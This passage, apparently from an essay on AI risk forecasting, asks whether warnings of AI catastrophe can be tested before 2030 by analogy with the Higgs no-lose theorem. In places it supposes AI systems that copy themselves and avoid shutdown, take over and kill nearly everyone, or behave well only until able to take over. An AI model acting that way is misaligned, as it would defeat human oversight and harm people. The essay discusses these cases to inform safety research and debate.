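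The participants then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point.

That is very little for one of the best questions, but there is a mathematical reason why questions that would narrow the gap are hard to find. Someone with consistent probabilities cannot expect new evidence to shift their forecast, on average, in a particular direction. If the two sides agree on how likely each answer is, the expected gap between them therefore stays the same. It can shrink on average only if they expect different answers and would also change their forecasts in response. Physicists were in that position before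 the Higgs discovery, but the worried experts and the sceptics disagreed mainly about what happens long after 2030, so even a surprising answer by then would leave most of the dispute unresolved. Over the next thousand years, their forecasts of severe harm from AI were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent soon afterwards. The forecasters included dated figures and later graded them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that events moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, this takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if computing power and the number of researchers grow more slowly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculates that,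 at a 65% pace, AI would automate coding in 2028.

Few people in this debate make predictions that could be proved wrong in this way, but even these grades are open to argument. In the scenario, models score 85% on a set of programming problems by mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80% that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in September. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls this "remarkably close", while the forecasters call progress on the test "surprisingly slow". Both can be right, because scores can be close to the target even if they rose slowly. The grade for how much AI speeds up research was even harder to settle. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that this grade was low mainly because they had changed their minds about the size of the speed-up, so it partly measured their revised estimate.

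These grades test how fast AI is advancing, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it is dangerous. The scenario has two endings: in one, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other, people slow down and keep control. Both follow the same events for most of 2027, so even if every date had been right, a reader could not have told from the early predictions which ending to expect.

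### Compute against the three conditions

Enno Fischer requires a no-lose theorem to have a win condition that experimenters can reach, plausible assumptions, and outcomes that all matter. Compute easily meets the first requirement, as the energy of a collider does. A developer can state the number of operations before training begins, without knowing how the model will behave, and can reach 10²⁶, as several already have.

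It fails the second condition. Researchers have measured how a language model's errors in predicting text fall as compute grows, and the relation is regular over many factors of ten. Predicting danger from compute would require a similar relation between compute and what a model tries to do, or at least between compute and the ability to overpower people, and no one has measured either.

Compute also fails the third condition. A catastrophe from a model trained with 10²⁷ operations would settle a great deal, but too late to help. If the model proved harmless, developers would still not know whether to worry about 10²⁸ operations, because MIRI could say that the dangerous level is higher and critics could say that there is none.

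### Research automation against the three conditions

Here the win condition is less exact, but someone could make it exact enough to test. An AI company could declare that AI had designed, trained and tested a new model without human decisions, and outside evaluators could check. The condition describes what the AI does, so it avoids the circularity of defining a level by whether the AI could kill everyone. Nobody knows when it will be met. If the warnings are right, meeting the condition is itself the dangerous step, a difficulty the LHC did not have, and "reasonable effort" cannot include risking everyone's lives, including those of the experimenters.

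Runaway progress requires r above 1 and no other bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. For that progress to lead to disaster, the resulting AI must also have harmful goals and the means to act on them. Physicists had tested their assumptions about the W boson's couplings before the LHC ran. Published estimates of r, by contrast, range from below 1 to above it, and the two sides of the AI dispute disagree most about what goals the AI would have.

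The result on the third condition is mixed. If AI took over all research and each doubling then took longer than the last, the models with r above 1 would be wrong, and a class of forecasts would lose its basis. We would learn something from a null result, which compute thresholds don't offer to a comparable degree. If progress did run away and people came to no harm, that would be strong evidence against the warning about goals, but only after a period that its proponents have not yet specified. Full automation could therefore come close to a decisive test of how fast AI can improve itself, but it provides no upper limit by which danger would have to appear.

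### Growth without a rule to break

In the Higgs argument, a measured constant made an amplitude grow with energy, and the rule that probabilities cannot exceed 1 meant that this growth could not continue beyond a calculable point. AI researchers have many growing quantities but no comparable rule for calculating where their growth must stop.

A success rate also cannot exceed 100%, but that is a limit of the test, and evaluators write harder tasks when AI systems approach it. Nobody has shown that task length, compute or research speed has a nearby ceiling. The runaway model comes closest to the physics, because infinite progress in four and a half years is as impossible as a probability of 260%, so something must stop the growth before then. But a shortage of chips or ideas could stop it at a level no better than a good human researcher, or far above. The impossibility shows that the runaway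 model fails somewhere, but it does not establish a level of ability by which harm must have appeared.

The scale is also a problem. Energy has a unit, and the Fermi constant set a limit in that unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale on which one step always means the same amount of improvement. For example, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's horizons and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So the horizon can double faster without ability improving faster.

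Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found "speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points" among them. They conclude that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. That describes the papers fairly, but it would be too strong as a claim about the subject, because some of the steps toward those futures can be tested.

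El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the evidence already counts against a critical level of ability beyond which progress would run away, because performance has followed smooth curves, with no sudden change, as compute has grown more than a millionfold. This is weak evidence. The amplitude in Fermi's theory of the weak force also grew smoothly, with no bend before the unitarity limit. Without a rule such as unitarity to locate a threshold, a smooth curve is compatible with one just ahead or with none at all.

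El Louadi names conditions that he considers necessary for a catastrophe and that nobody had observed by November 2025. One is sustained self-improvement by AI without human direction. People could observe this before any disaster, so his position is open to evidence on this point.

### What conditional predictions can still test

The best way to test the warnings in advance is to break them into steps and attach a condition and a probability to each. Physicists do something similar with the Higgs couplings, which would set an energy limit only if a deviation were confirmed.

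An observer could test for runaway progress without waiting for superintelligence, because the first two or three doublings would be enough to tell r = 1.2 from r = 0.8. But companies keep adding chips, so someone would have to separate the effect of software from that of hardware, and the companies would have to publish the data. Smaller experiments could begin now.

Even a vague claim is easier to judge if it comes with a date and a probability. In 2025 Anthropic said it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. A writer at Redwood Research expected that prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027, and complained that some of the company's statements seemed to imply a probability above 50% and others only a substantial chance. The company should lose more credibility for being wrong if it gave the higher probability.

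The claim that alignment methods will fail in a much more capable AI is harder to test, but smaller versions of it can be tested. Each new generation of models is more capable than the one on which developers worked out their methods. Before the next generation arrives, both sides could give a probability that severely harmful actions will become more frequent in a fixed set of simulated incidents. Suppose the claim's proponents say 60% and its critics say 20%. An increase would triple the odds in the proponents' favour, and any other result would halve them. After several generations, the combined results would have shifted the odds substantially towards one side.

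Yudkowsky could reply that good results would not reassure him, because a model that cannot yet take over has reason to behave well. But then he would have to give good results nearly the same probability as the critics do, so bad results would not support him either. Such a series of tests would show whether repairs keep up as models improve, but not what the first model able to take over would do.
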